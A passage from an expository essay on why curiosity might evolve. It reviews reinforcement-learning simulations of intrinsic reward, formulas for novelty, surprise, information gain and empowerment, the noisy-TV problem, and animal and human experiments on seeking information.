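With the best reward function, the bird ate about 375 times as many worms as it did with a reward only for eating. Much of this gap arose because the bird rewarded only for eating had a poor model of its world, in which the chance of finding a worm depended only on where the bird was, not on whether it had just looked there. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor and then finds nothing on the next 99 visits. In its model, the chance of a worm in that corridor is still 1 per cent, while the chance in the other corridors, where it has never found one, is zero. The next worm always appears in a different corridor and stays there until the bird eats it, so the bird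 keeps checking the one corridor where there can't be a worm. This would explain why it ate only about one worm on average.

The bird also always took the action its model rated highest, whereas the agents in the first two simulations sometimes acted at random. Occasional random moves would have let it get unstuck. Random movement is a fairer comparison, and the best reward function led to nearly seven times as many worms as random movement did. The exact numbers also depend on the set-up. In Sorg and colleagues' very similar experiment, the same two weights led to 745 worms.

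Singh and colleagues supplied the measure of how recently the bird had taken an action. They chose it because they expected that a reward for eating wouldn't guide the bird and that systematic exploration would help. Their search only had to find how much weight to give this measure relative to eating. The result therefore shows that selection would favour a taste for neglected actions in a bird like this if some birds already had one, but not how the taste would arise.

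The three simulations also contained nothing that could injure or kill the agent, so it lost only time by exploring. A predator in one of the corridors might have changed the best weights a great deal.

### When the rewards have to evolve

In their first two simulations, Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list, and in the third they searched systematically through combinations of two weights. They didn't simulate evolution, and they say that the framework doesn't depend on any particular evolutionary process. But a real population can reach a good reward function only through mutations to the ones it already has. In the hungry-thirsty world, many of the 3,240 reward functions beat the best fitness-based one, so a population wouldn't have had to find a single perfect combination. But only a fairly narrow range of thirst penalties worked well, and a mutation that overshot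 it would have left the animal carrying it worse off.

Earlier researchers did let rewards evolve. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put a population of simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks. An action network chose its movements and changed as it learned. An evaluation network rated how good its current situation was, and it stayed as the creature had inherited it. The reward was the change in this rating from one moment to the next:

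reward = current rating − previous rating

A creature that inherited a high rating for being near plants would learn to approach them. Singh and colleagues point out that this differs from their own framework because the creatures inherit something closer to a value function, with judgements that other learners would have to form from experience.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world because the original report gave few settings and no statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each type of creature for up to 2,000 steps. They also replaced the networks with short lists of rules in some of the trials. The table shows how many steps populations lasted on average:

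| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed network) | 905 | |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Adding evolution to learning helped, but by only about 6 per cent with neural networks. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement. Replacing the networks with rules made a bigger difference. But 2,000 steps leave little time for evolution, and Ackley and Littman described some of their most interesting effects in runs of more than three million steps.

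One of these was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn gradually becomes inborn. The creatures first learned to approach plants, and later generations approached them without learning. In another, which Ackley and Littman called shielding, inborn behaviour became so good that a faulty evaluation network no longer did much harm, so selection stopped correcting it. In the case of curiosity, the Baldwin effect could turn a discovery that every generation makes into an instinct, and shielding could let an inherited preference survive because it has become harmless, even if it isn't useful.

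Batali and Grundy (*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, 1996) thought that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation too easy, because their evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these determined whether it reproduced or died. Batali and Grundy gave their agents only a number identifying the current state of the world. Each of their three worlds had 16 states, with four possible actions in each. A state added −1, 0 or +1 to an agent's fitness. Agents inherited a network that judged these states, passed it on with mutations, and in most versions learned from its judgements.

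In the world where this worked best, the correlation between the inherited judgements and the true values reached about 0.7 after 200 generations. It reached 0.4 in a second world and levelled off near 0.25 in a third. Learning was useful mainly in the first world. Batali and Grundy think this was because that world had simple rules for which states were good and for what each action did. Selection could produce accurate judgements of the states, and individuals could learn the effects of the actions.

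Some of the mistakes in the inherited judgements were useful. In the best world, state 14 added nothing to fitness, but one agent's network rated it highly. From state 12, an agent couldn't reach any state worth +1, and two of the four possible actions led to state 13, worth −1. Because the agent overvalued state 14, it learned to go there and avoid the loss. As in the hungry-thirsty world, the most useful reward differed from fitness, but here it came from mutation and selection.

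Rewarding only one useful thing can have the opposite effect. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. When energy was their only reward, the agents learned to lose interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a reward for mating, which Griffioen and colleagues compare to an orgasm, fixed this. Learning could then keep imperfect agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction.

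Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, ran a more recent simulation without defining fitness in advance. Its creatures eat plants, grow and breed, and they die if they run out of energy or suffer too much damage. Each creature inherits from its mother a set of numbers that determine how rewarding various things are, along with expectations about how much reward each will bring. It adjusts these numbers based on its own experience before passing them on. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that it had at first found rewarding, did more of a helpful one, and responded appropriately to new objects. However, genes don't carry what a parent has learned about its rewards, so this population had a faster way of adapting than natural selection.

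These simulations show that useful inherited rewards can evolve, but they aren't good tests of whether curiosity would. In Batali and Grundy's worlds and in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's reconstruction, the inherited network evaluated only the current situation and the state of the body. It had no record of where the agent had been, so evolution couldn't have produced a reward for novelty, even if one would have been useful.

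### Can curiosity appear without being put in?

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) start from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life exposes an animal to experiences that bring it more reward later. They used a computer to search for short programs that would make an artificial agent curious. Each program combined up to seven operations, such as training a small neural network or comparing two predictions, to turn the agent's experience into an intrinsic reward. After removing duplicates and programs that couldn't work, Alet and colleagues had about 52,000 candidates and tested half of them.

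Only about 0.5 per cent of the programs were clearly better than the rest. The best one trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the situation that followed it, and gives a high reward when the predictions for two successive situations differ greatly. Alet and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal like it. Simulated robots learned to move roughly as well with the best programs as with curiosity methods designed by people.

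This is weak evidence that selection for fitness leads to curiosity, because the first search scored programs by how many squares of a room the agent visited. The search could only find ways of exploring, since exploration was its goal. A second search is more relevant. In a game about landing a spacecraft, which has a score of its own, Alet and colleagues looked for the best way to combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward. When the intrinsic reward is small, the best rule they found is roughly

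reward = (1 − t/T) × intrinsic + (t/T) × extrinsic

where t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. A newborn agent cares almost entirely about exploring, and an old one mostly about the score. This agrees with the case of the untried tree, where exploring is worth less when few visits remain. But it comes from a single game, and Alet and colleagues had already supplied a good intrinsic reward for the rule to use.

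Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, come closest to answering the objection that researchers supply the curiosity. Their reward function was a neural network whose input was the agent's entire life so far, and they did not program it to count visits or measure novelty. Each agent began life behaving at random and learned only from the rewards this network gave it. Zheng and colleagues then adjusted the network to increase the total extrinsic reward that agents collected over their lives, and only the network carried over from one life to the next.

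In one set of worlds, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a group of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place throughout a life of 200 attempts, but its position varied between lives. The network learned to reward the agent for going to places it hadn't visited. Once the agent had found the goal, the network rewarded it for going back there instead of exploring, because each life had only one goal. Two standard curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

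In another set, the agent chose among three objects. Their values changed from life to life but stayed the same within each one:

| Object | Possible values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that never experimented would do best to choose C every time, getting 0.25 on average. An agent that tries both A and C and then stays with the better one gets about 0.40 per attempt after that. B can't be better than C, so trying it is always a waste. The learned reward function encouraged the agent to try A and C once each and discouraged it from going near B. The same search therefore produced curiosity about some uncertain objects and avoidance of another.

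The network needed a record of the past to do this. When Zheng and colleagues tried a version that could respond only to the present moment, it performed poorly. This supports the view that evolution couldn't have produced a reward for curiosity in the older simulations.

Zheng and colleagues adjusted the reward function in a way that is less like evolution. They calculated how a small change in the function would alter what the agent learned, and so how much extrinsic reward it would collect. They could then change thousands of numbers in the right direction at once. Natural selection works on random mutations, without any such calculation. The experiments show that a search for lifetime success can lead to curiosity in suitable worlds, but they don't show that mutation and selection would produce it in a reasonable time.

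Instead of a reward, agents can inherit a whole way of behaving, including how to respond to what they discover, as in a method called RL². These agents did better than those with learned rewards, mainly because they already knew how to move around, while the others started with random behaviour. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down, the inherited behaviour worked badly. The learned reward function could still train a new agent, because it rewarded where the agent got to, whatever movements took it there. Selection might therefore favour a reward for exploring over a habit of exploring when bodies or circumstances vary too much for the same movements to work. This may be true of a growing animal, whose limbs change in length and strength.

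### A difference of degree

In all three of their simulations, Singh and colleagues used the same search to find rewards for food and rewards for other things, and both kinds were selected because agents with them ended up fitter. They therefore treat the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward as one of degree. Barto, Singh and Lewis describe it as a continuum in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*.

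Actions in the simulations differ in how directly they add to fitness. Eating a worm adds to it immediately. Drinking adds to it only by making the next meal possible. Opening a box can lead to a meal on the next step, or only after thousands of steps if the boxes are still empty. Entering a corridor the bird hasn't checked lately may lead to nothing, and helps only because doing so regularly leads to more worms.

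It is hard to distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. In their first paper, Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, yet the two work in much the same way in their simulations. Neither drinking nor opening a box adds any fitness, and the agent can't keep eating without doing both. Drinking seems extrinsic because real animals die without water, while opening boxes seems intrinsic because it looks like play.

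This conclusion is about why selection favours a reward. Curiosity may differ more sharply from other rewards in how it works. To find novelty rewarding, an animal needs some record of its past, which a taste for sugar doesn't require.

Singh and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason why typical intrinsic rewards often depend on inner states such as memory. Surroundings differ from one animal's life to the next, but the machinery for memory and learning stays much the same. Selection can therefore tie a reward to what the animal remembers, such as not having done something lately, and the reward can work even in places no ancestor saw.

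## What should a curious animal find rewarding?

In Singh and colleagues' third simulation, the bird that ate the most worms was rewarded for actions it hadn't taken recently. The researchers didn't try other kinds of curiosity, which might have served it better. An animal could instead find it rewarding to visit unfamiliar places, encounter events it didn't expect, work on tasks it is getting better at, or be in situations that leave it many options. These can all look like curiosity to someone watching for a few minutes, but they lead to different behaviour over a lifetime. So the claim that evolution favoured curiosity is incomplete until we know what a curious animal finds rewarding.

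### Five possible rewards

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, give formulas for several of these rewards, using a simulated learner that keeps count of everything it meets. The novelty of a situation s depends on how often the learner has been in it:

novelty = −log₂ [ (C(s) + 1/N) / (T + 1) ]

Here C(s) is the number of times the learner has been in s, T is the sum of these counts over all situations, and N is the number of different situations in its world. The fraction is roughly the share of its life it has spent in s. The added 1/N and 1 keep the result finite for a situation it has never visited.

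Surprise depends on what the learner expected:

surprise = −log₂ P(s′ | s, a)

P(s′ | s, a) is the learner's estimate of the chance that action a in situation s will lead to situation s′. An outcome carries 1 bit of surprise if the learner gave it a chance of 1/2, and 3 bits if the learner gave it a chance of 1/8.

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) criticise many studies for using "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, although they are very different. A tourist on her first day in Rome expects to see buildings she has never seen before, so they are novel but don't surprise her. She would be surprised to see her dentist walk past the Colosseum, even though he is familiar to her.

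Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the learner's estimates:

information gain = sum over x of P_old(x) log₂ [ P_old(x) / P_new(x) ]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and P_old and P_new are the learner's estimates before and after it sees what happened. If the estimates stay the same, the information gain is zero.

Learning progress is an improvement in the learner's predictions:

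learning progress = prediction error before − prediction error after

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, measures learning by how compactly the learner can store its experience. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, is a short description that covers many observations of falling apples. The learner's reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a better description, so a pattern stops being interesting once the learner has mastered it. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes a similar drive, proposed by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, to seek activities that maximise the learner's progress.

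Schmidhuber thinks designers should build this drive into artificial learners that have limited computing power and very rare external rewards. This closely resembles the sparse-reward argument. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, and acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Empowerment is the amount of control that a situation gives the agent:

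empowerment = max over ways of choosing A of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

H is entropy, a measure of how varied or uncertain something is. H(S′) measures how varied the next situation can be, and H(S′ | A) measures how uncertain it remains once we know the agent's action. A hall with eight doors to eight different rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If every door led to the same room, or to a room picked at random, the empowerment would be zero.

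### Two toys and a noisy television

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, imagine a child with two new toys. One lights up when she presses a button, and the other flickers at random whatever she does. To put numbers on this, suppose the light is either on or off after each press, and the child estimates the chance that it will be on as

(times it came on + ½) / (presses + 1)

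Suppose also that the flickering toy comes on in exactly half of the first hundred presses. The table shows the rewards, in bits, that she could get from each toy on the first press and the hundred-and-first:

| | Reliable toy, press 1 | Reliable toy, press 101 | Flickering toy, press 1 | Flickering toy, press 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gain | 0.21 | Almost 0 | 0.21 | 0.00007 |
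| Learning progress (average) | 0.58 | Almost 0 | −0.21 | Almost 0 |
| Empowerment, as she estimates it | 0 | Nearly 1 | 0 | 0 |

If she liked surprise, she would never put the flickering toy down. A thousand presses would give her about 1,000 bits from that toy and fewer than 6 from the reliable one. If she liked information gain, both toys would interest her equally at first, and soon neither would. If she liked empowerment, she would stay with the reliable toy even when she had nothing left to learn from it. (This assumes that she has also seen often enough what happens when she leaves the button alone.)

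The learning progress is negative because the child's estimate becomes less accurate. After one press of the flickering toy, she raises her estimate of the chance that it will do the same thing again from 50 per cent, which happened to be right, to 75 per cent. There is still information gain because her beliefs have changed.

A child who liked novelty would behave differently depending on how she divided up her world. If each toy counted as one situation, a toy she had pressed a hundred times would have a novelty of about 1 bit and an untouched toy in the cupboard about 9 bits, so she would go to the cupboard. But if the flickering toy had a screen full of random dots and each pattern counted as a new situation, she would never run out of novelty.

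Computer scientists call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows endless static. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe real agents that seek out whatever they predict badly and that stop exploring a simulated world to watch random noise. Methods that count how often an agent has seen each situation can have the same problem, because a random picture may never appear twice. Schmidhuber thinks a learner should find static as boring as a dark room, because it makes no progress with either once it can predict everything in the room, and the static always stays unpredictable.

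One remedy is to ignore anything that the agent's actions don't affect. This works for a television across the room, but Aubret and colleagues note that it fails when the agent's own actions produce the randomness, as when a child rolls dice. Another is to train several models of the world and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Once all the models have learned that a die is fair, they give the same odds for each face, even though none of them can predict the next roll. This method takes a lot of computation. Aubret and colleagues conclude that information gain is a powerful idea in theory but hard to estimate in difficult tasks.

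Seeking information gain doesn't fully protect against fixation on noise. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, point out that someone who doesn't know the television is noisy might watch it forever, hoping to find a hidden message. The child with the flickering toy avoids this only because she is able to conclude that it is on half the time, with no pattern. In one of Mantiuk and colleagues' simulations, an agent that learned from images and sought information gain became fixated on walls that moved at random, and seldom reached the places that mattered.

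An animal could measure surprise by comparing what it expected with what happened, but to measure information gain it has to compare its beliefs before and after. Selection might have favoured the simpler measure, surprise, if ancestral animals seldom met anything like a noisy television. But running water and leaves in the wind are hard to predict in detail, so they would often have distracted an animal that found all surprise equally rewarding.

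### Six rewards in thousands of mazes

Gruaz and colleagues compared how well six rewards worked in artificial worlds. The first four were novelty, surprise, information gain and an estimated form of empowerment. The fifth combined surprise with a reward for varied actions. It came from the maximum occupancy principle, a theory that animals try to keep their future as varied as possible. The sixth, successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration, favours places that are easy to reach from the agent's current position but hard to reach from elsewhere, such as the far side of a bottleneck.

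Each world was a maze with 100 situations. In the five main classes, 64 of these were in four rooms and the rest formed corridors:

| Class | What makes it different | A comparable situation in life |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | |
| Sink | 50 extra one-way routes lead into one room | Scrolling on a phone |
| Source | 50 extra one-way routes lead out of one room | Being at an airport |
| Stochastic | In one room, every action leads to a random neighbouring place | Buying a lottery ticket |
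| Mixed | One room of each kind | |

The agents didn't know the layout at first, but they remembered everything they had seen and planned ahead. Gruaz and colleagues let them explore 50 different worlds of each class for 2,000 steps. They measured how many situations an agent never reached, how wrong it was about where actions led, and how unevenly it spread its visits. Uneven visits matter in a changing world because an agent may miss food that appears in a place it rarely checks. If it divides its time equally between two places, it returns to each every two steps on average. If it spends 90 per cent of its time in one, it returns to the other only every ten steps.

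Agents that sought novelty always spread their visits most evenly. Those that sought surprise or information gain usually did better at discovering situations and learning where actions led, because they tried every action. In worlds with a sink, however, trying every action meant they kept falling into it, and the novelty seekers discovered situations faster. In worlds with a source, an agent had to return to the same room many times to learn where all its exits led. Novelty seekers avoided this, so their knowledge of the world was less accurate.

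The surprise-seekers stayed too long in the random room, which is the noisy-TV problem again. The agents that sought empowerment did badly everywhere, because they had to estimate how much control each place would give them, and a place they hadn't tried seemed to give none. Gruaz and colleagues note that researchers designed empowerment for finding places with a lot of control, and usually assumed that the agent already knows how its world works.

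The layout of a maze could reverse the ranking. In another set of worlds, four situations formed a sink and the other 96 lay either in a line or in a branching tree. Novelty was among the best rewards in the line, but in the tree it was among the worst for discovery and for learning where actions led, because an agent heading for one new place can overlook the branches it passes. With more routes into the sink, novelty performed better relative to most of the other rewards.

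Gruaz and colleagues then varied the branching, the number of rooms and their size to make 135 further classes, with 100 worlds in each. Information gain was generally best for discovery and accuracy, and novelty for even visits. They also tried combining the two:

reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With an equal mix (α = 0.5), agents came close to the best result in every class and on all three measures. Some mixtures occasionally beat every reward used alone.

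None of these is a measure of fitness, or even of food, so Gruaz and colleagues put an extrinsic reward somewhere in each world and timed how long agents took to reach it. Information gain worked best when the reward was there from the start. It also worked best when the reward appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location, because the agent could use its accurate map to get there. Novelty worked best when the reward appeared late and the agent had to come across it. A mixture with α at 0.75 came close to the best in all three cases.

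Gruaz and colleagues conclude that whether a form of curiosity is optimal depends on the environment and the goal. This complicates evolutionary explanations, because we know only roughly what choices ancestral animals faced. Experimenters can also favour one answer by accident. For example, a maze with few branches and many traps gives novelty an advantage that it might not have in a forest.

The mixture's success makes the difficulty less serious. If a liking for both novelty and information works in nearly every environment, selection could have favoured it in many different ancestral worlds. But the extrinsic reward was equally likely to appear anywhere in the maze, so every part was equally worth knowing. If food had usually been in one kind of place, a liking for that kind of place might have worked better than all six rewards. The agents also had perfect memory, unlike Singh and colleagues'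 bird, and nothing in the mazes could kill them.

Danger can change which rewards work best. Mantiuk and colleagues simulated a small world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, where an agent couldn't control where it ended up. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most places, but it kept going onto the ice to learn how it worked and often slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it never left its starting place. An agent that added the two rewards explored most of the world, avoided the ice once it had recognised it, and discovered more places per death. In a world with lava, empowerment is useful as a form of caution, although Gruaz and colleagues' results would suggest that it is useless for exploring.

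### When the past predicts the future

Dubey and Griffiths ask what an animal should be curious about if the purpose of curiosity is to be ready for whatever comes next. Suppose the animal has met thing k on h_k occasions. In their model, the chance that it knows how to respond is

c_k = 1 − e^(−h_k)

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. If p_k is the chance that the animal will need to respond to k, the value of everything it knows is

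V = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

The animal should explore whatever raises V fastest. For thing k this rate is p_k × e^(−h_k), which is the formula for curiosity that they tested with trivia questions. The table compares a world in which the animal is equally likely to need everything with one in which its need for a thing is proportional to how often it has met it:

| Times met | Chance of knowing the response | Curiosity if all needs are equal | Curiosity if familiar things recur |
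|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In the world where familiar things recur, new things are unlikely to matter, and the animal already knows how to respond to the most familiar ones. Dubey and Griffiths think some psychologists have linked curiosity to novelty, and others to a gap in knowledge or to learning progress, because each theory describes good behaviour in a different kind of world.

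The past may be a poor guide for a young animal leaving home to settle elsewhere, so it may make sense for that animal to like novelty. An animal that stays in one valley will keep meeting the same plants and neighbours. For this animal, the model predicts no curiosity about things it has never met, which goes too far because the animal could then never start learning about them. Adding a small chance that it will need something new would fix this.

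In the trivia experiment, Dubey and Griffiths analysed the choices of 220 people, after leaving out those who had looked at almost none or almost all of the answers. People whose quiz was weighted towards questions they felt confident about were most likely to look up answers they were moderately sure of. Those whose quiz drew questions at random looked up more of the answers they were least sure of. Earlier, when they only rated their curiosity, both groups were most curious about questions they felt moderately confident about, though the relationship was weak. Perhaps this is because people normally expect familiar topics to come up again.

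### Is food only a means?

In the accounts so far, exploration is valuable because of what it eventually brings, such as food or useful knowledge. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue instead that intrinsic motivation is the basic objective of behaviour and that food is only a means to it. In their view, an animal drinks so that it can keep moving and exploring, and its thirst is a temporary drive that serves this purpose.

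They give two main reasons. First, they argue that an animal that only maximised extrinsic reward would settle into a few fixed routines as it learned, whereas real animals keep exploring after they have eaten and drunk enough. Second, they argue that if an animal has many separate goals, something has to choose which one to pursue, something else has to govern that choice, and so on. A single permanent objective would end this regress.

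Neither reason is decisive. The first counts against an animal that lives in an unchanging world and wants only food, but not against one that also finds novelty or information rewarding. The regress could end with a simple rule, such as acting on whichever need is strongest.

The version of the theory that Moreno-Bote and colleagues discuss most is the maximum occupancy principle. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, set it out in detail. The agent tries to make its future actions and situations as varied as possible by maximising the expected value of

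sum over future steps t of γᵗ [ H(action) + βH(next situation | action) ]

H(action) is high when the agent's choices are varied. The other term is high when the results of those choices are hard to predict, and β sets that term's weight. A dead agent has no choices, so its reward is zero from then on.

A simple case shows how a desire for variety can lead an agent to seek food. Let β be zero, and suppose the agent can move in four directions. Wandering at random gives it 2 bits per step, so with γ at 0.9, wandering forever is worth 20 bits. Suppose the agent has energy for five more steps, and food five steps away would keep it alive forever. Wandering until it starves is worth 8.2 bits. Walking straight to the food gives it no variety for five steps, but the wandering it can do afterwards is worth 11.8 bits when discounted to the present, so it should walk to the food.

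If the food is ten steps away and the agent has energy for exactly ten, the figures become 13.0 bits for wandering and 7.0 for eating. By its own standard, the agent does better to wander until it starves. With γ at 0.99, the figures are 19 bits for wandering and 181 for eating. The principle therefore makes an agent look after itself only if the agent gives enough weight to the future.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated such an agent in four rooms, each with food in one corner. It visited all the rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food but sometimes acted at random mostly stayed near one food source. In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The mouse that followed the occupancy principle lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive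 went clockwise 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers adjusted the comparison agents to live about as long on average as the occupancy agents. The simulations therefore show that the occupancy agents behaved in more varied ways, not that they survived better. None of the comparison agents in these two tests had a reward for novelty or information, and such a reward might also have produced varied behaviour.

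The principle also describes something slightly different from curiosity. Its agents already knew how their simulated worlds worked, and they would go on varying their behaviour when they had nothing left to learn. This fits some kinds of play better than a child's wish to know what is rattling inside a toy car. When Gruaz and colleagues' agents had to learn about an unknown maze, the occupancy reward worked less well than novelty, surprise or information gain, both for discovering places and for learning where actions led. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also note that a gambler following the principle would stay at an enormous roulette wheel for ever because it offers so many possible bets.

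The occupancy principle is a proximate explanation of what organises an animal's behaviour, so it is compatible with an ultimate one. Selection could have favoured animals that keep their options open because they tended to leave more descendants. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* suggests that intrinsic motivation in general may have evolved because it leads to knowledge and skills that later help with survival and reproduction. Moreno-Bote and colleagues themselves suggest that pain and fatigue may have evolved as warnings that keep an animal away from injury and death.

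The claim that food is only a means is harder to accept, even at the proximate level. An animal that wanted sugar only for the energy to keep moving would refuse ice cream after a full dinner, but people eat it. Animals may want both food and variety for their own sake.

The two accounts do compete if variety is supposed to explain all behaviour without reference to reproduction. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. Selection can favour this if it leaves more young, but it ends the salmon's own future choices. One could save the principle by counting the variety in other animals' lives. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that kept a gate open for a pet when the pet's movements counted towards the agent's own objective. For the salmon, this explanation would have to say why the futures of its own young count for much more than those of other fish, and the usual answer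 is that its young carry its genes.

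## Do animals and people seek novelty that earns them nothing?

Animals may explore for reasons other than curiosity. A bear may turn over a log because it expects grubs, or because it has often found grubs under logs. If the sparse-reward argument is right and exploring is a primary reward, animals should also explore when they have nothing else to gain, and sometimes even give up food or comfort to do it.

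### Hull's theory and its critics

Hull's drive theory traced all motivation to bodily needs, which ruled out seeking novelty for its own sake. Under this theory, a monkey could enjoy exploring only if exploring had earlier led to food, water, sex or relief from pain.

Experiments, mostly from the mid-twentieth century, made this hard to believe. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked at their puzzles without being fed for it, and he concluded that they had a separate drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues list other findings that didn't fit. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats crossed a painful electrified grid to reach them. Experimenters could also use the chance to explore as a reward for other behaviour. Even eating was a problem for Hull, because animals eagerly eat tasty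 food that has no obvious benefit for their bodies.

Harlow responded by adding another drive to the list of basic drives. Kidd and Hayden point out that psychologists who treated curiosity as a basic drive had in effect given up on finding a direct cause for it.

The experiments alone don't rule out that the animals had learned to associate exploring with food, because they had eaten many meals beforehand and might have explored before some of them. Psychologists rejected this explanation mainly because exploration starts so early and lasts so long. According to Kidd and Hayden, G. Stanley Hall and Theodate Smith used mothers' reports in 1903 to date staring to the second week of life and "curiosity proper" to around the fifth month. A five-month-old has had hundreds of feeds, but they mostly followed crying and suckling, not exploring.

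The other argument is that a learned reward would have faded. In the update rule from the berry example, with a learning rate of 0.5, a place that no longer led to anything good would lose half its remaining value on each visit, leaving less than a thousandth after ten visits. This argument is weaker than the one about infants, because animals are slow to give up on something that brought food only now and then, and exploring usually brings rewards just as irregularly.

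The experiments also have other possible explanations. The monkey at the window might have expected to see something useful. It might also have been bored in its cage, and the rat might have crossed the grid to get away from where it started. Hull's theory still wouldn't explain boredom, since a change of scene doesn't meet a bodily need. But if the monkey was bored, it wanted something to happen and didn't care whether it learned anything. A better test would offer two equally eventful options, only one of which was informative.

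### Paying for news that changes nothing

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, gave 565 people and four monkeys a choice of this kind. On each trial, a person chose between two gambles. Each gamble showed four stacks of coins, and the person won a random stack from the gamble they chose. If that gamble had a certain colour, they found out immediately which stack they had won, but they could do nothing with this information to change the amount. The monkeys played for juice and chose by moving their eyes. When they picked an uninformative gamble, they still saw a cue, but it was unrelated to how much juice was coming.

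People chose the informative gamble 69 per cent of the time. On average they gave up 1 cent of expected winnings for the information, or 17 per cent of what a typical gamble paid. One monkey gave up 0.048 millilitres of juice, or 16 per cent.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues showed the monkeys the outcome shortly before the juice arrived on every trial, whichever gamble they had chosen, so that they would not need earlier news to get ready to drink. People who reported afterwards that colour stood for information, not for extra coins, still valued the information more when the outcome was more uncertain, so a mistaken belief that one colour paid more probably doesn't explain the result.

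The effect in people is smaller than it first looks. They paid 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes, but they also paid 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. If so, only about a third of the 1.06 cents was for reducing uncertainty. All four monkeys clearly valued information more when it resolved more uncertainty, but only 12 per cent of the people showed this clearly in their individual results.

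The experiment also doesn't fully rule out learned reward, because the informative cues predicted juice or money. Suppose a gamble pays 2 or 10 cents with equal probability. An informative cue is then worth 2 or 10 cents, for an average of 6, and an uninformative cue is always worth 6, so ordinary learned reward gives no reason to prefer the informative gamble. But if good news pleases a person a quarter more than equally bad news disappoints them, the good cue feels like a gain of 5 cents and the bad cue like a loss of 4, which makes the informative gamble worth (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 cents more on average. If the gamble pays 5 or 7 cents, the advantage falls to about 0.13 cents. Even if this person had no curiosity, they would therefore value information more when there was more uncertainty, as Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found.

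Studies of curiosity about something other than the next reward avoid this difficulty. *The seductive lure of curiosity*, by FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, reviews several, including some in which people ask for information that upsets them.

### Risking a shock for a magic trick

In the first experiment of *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020), 32 people watched 45 short films of magic tricks and looked at pictures of 45 foods. They rated how curious they were about each trick, or how much they wanted each food, on a scale of 1 to 7. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six, and they could accept or decline. Winning improved their chances of learning the trick's secret or getting the food after the session, while losing made an electric shock more likely.

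Lau and colleagues set each person's shock to be uncomfortable but not painful, and the electrodes stayed on throughout. They also asked people not to eat for two hours beforehand, so they were comparing curiosity with mild hunger.

People declined more often when a shock was more likely, and accepted more often when they were more curious. Desire for the food had a similar effect. To test whether curiosity made people too optimistic about the wheel, Lau and colleagues had another 29 people estimate their chance of winning before they decided. People gambled more often when they were more curious, but curiosity made no detectable difference to their estimates.

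Nobody received a shock at the end. In the later experiments, people rated their expectation of a shock, and 89 per cent gave it 3 or more out of 5.

In the experiments with magic tricks, people seem on the whole to have disliked the shock, since they avoided gambles that made it likely. They had also already felt it, so curiosity about the shock itself is less likely to have attracted them. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes experiments in which people had nothing to do but think and could give themselves electric shocks. A large majority tried all four kinds, and many later said they had been curious about them. Fewer people shocked themselves when they had been able to try each strength beforehand.

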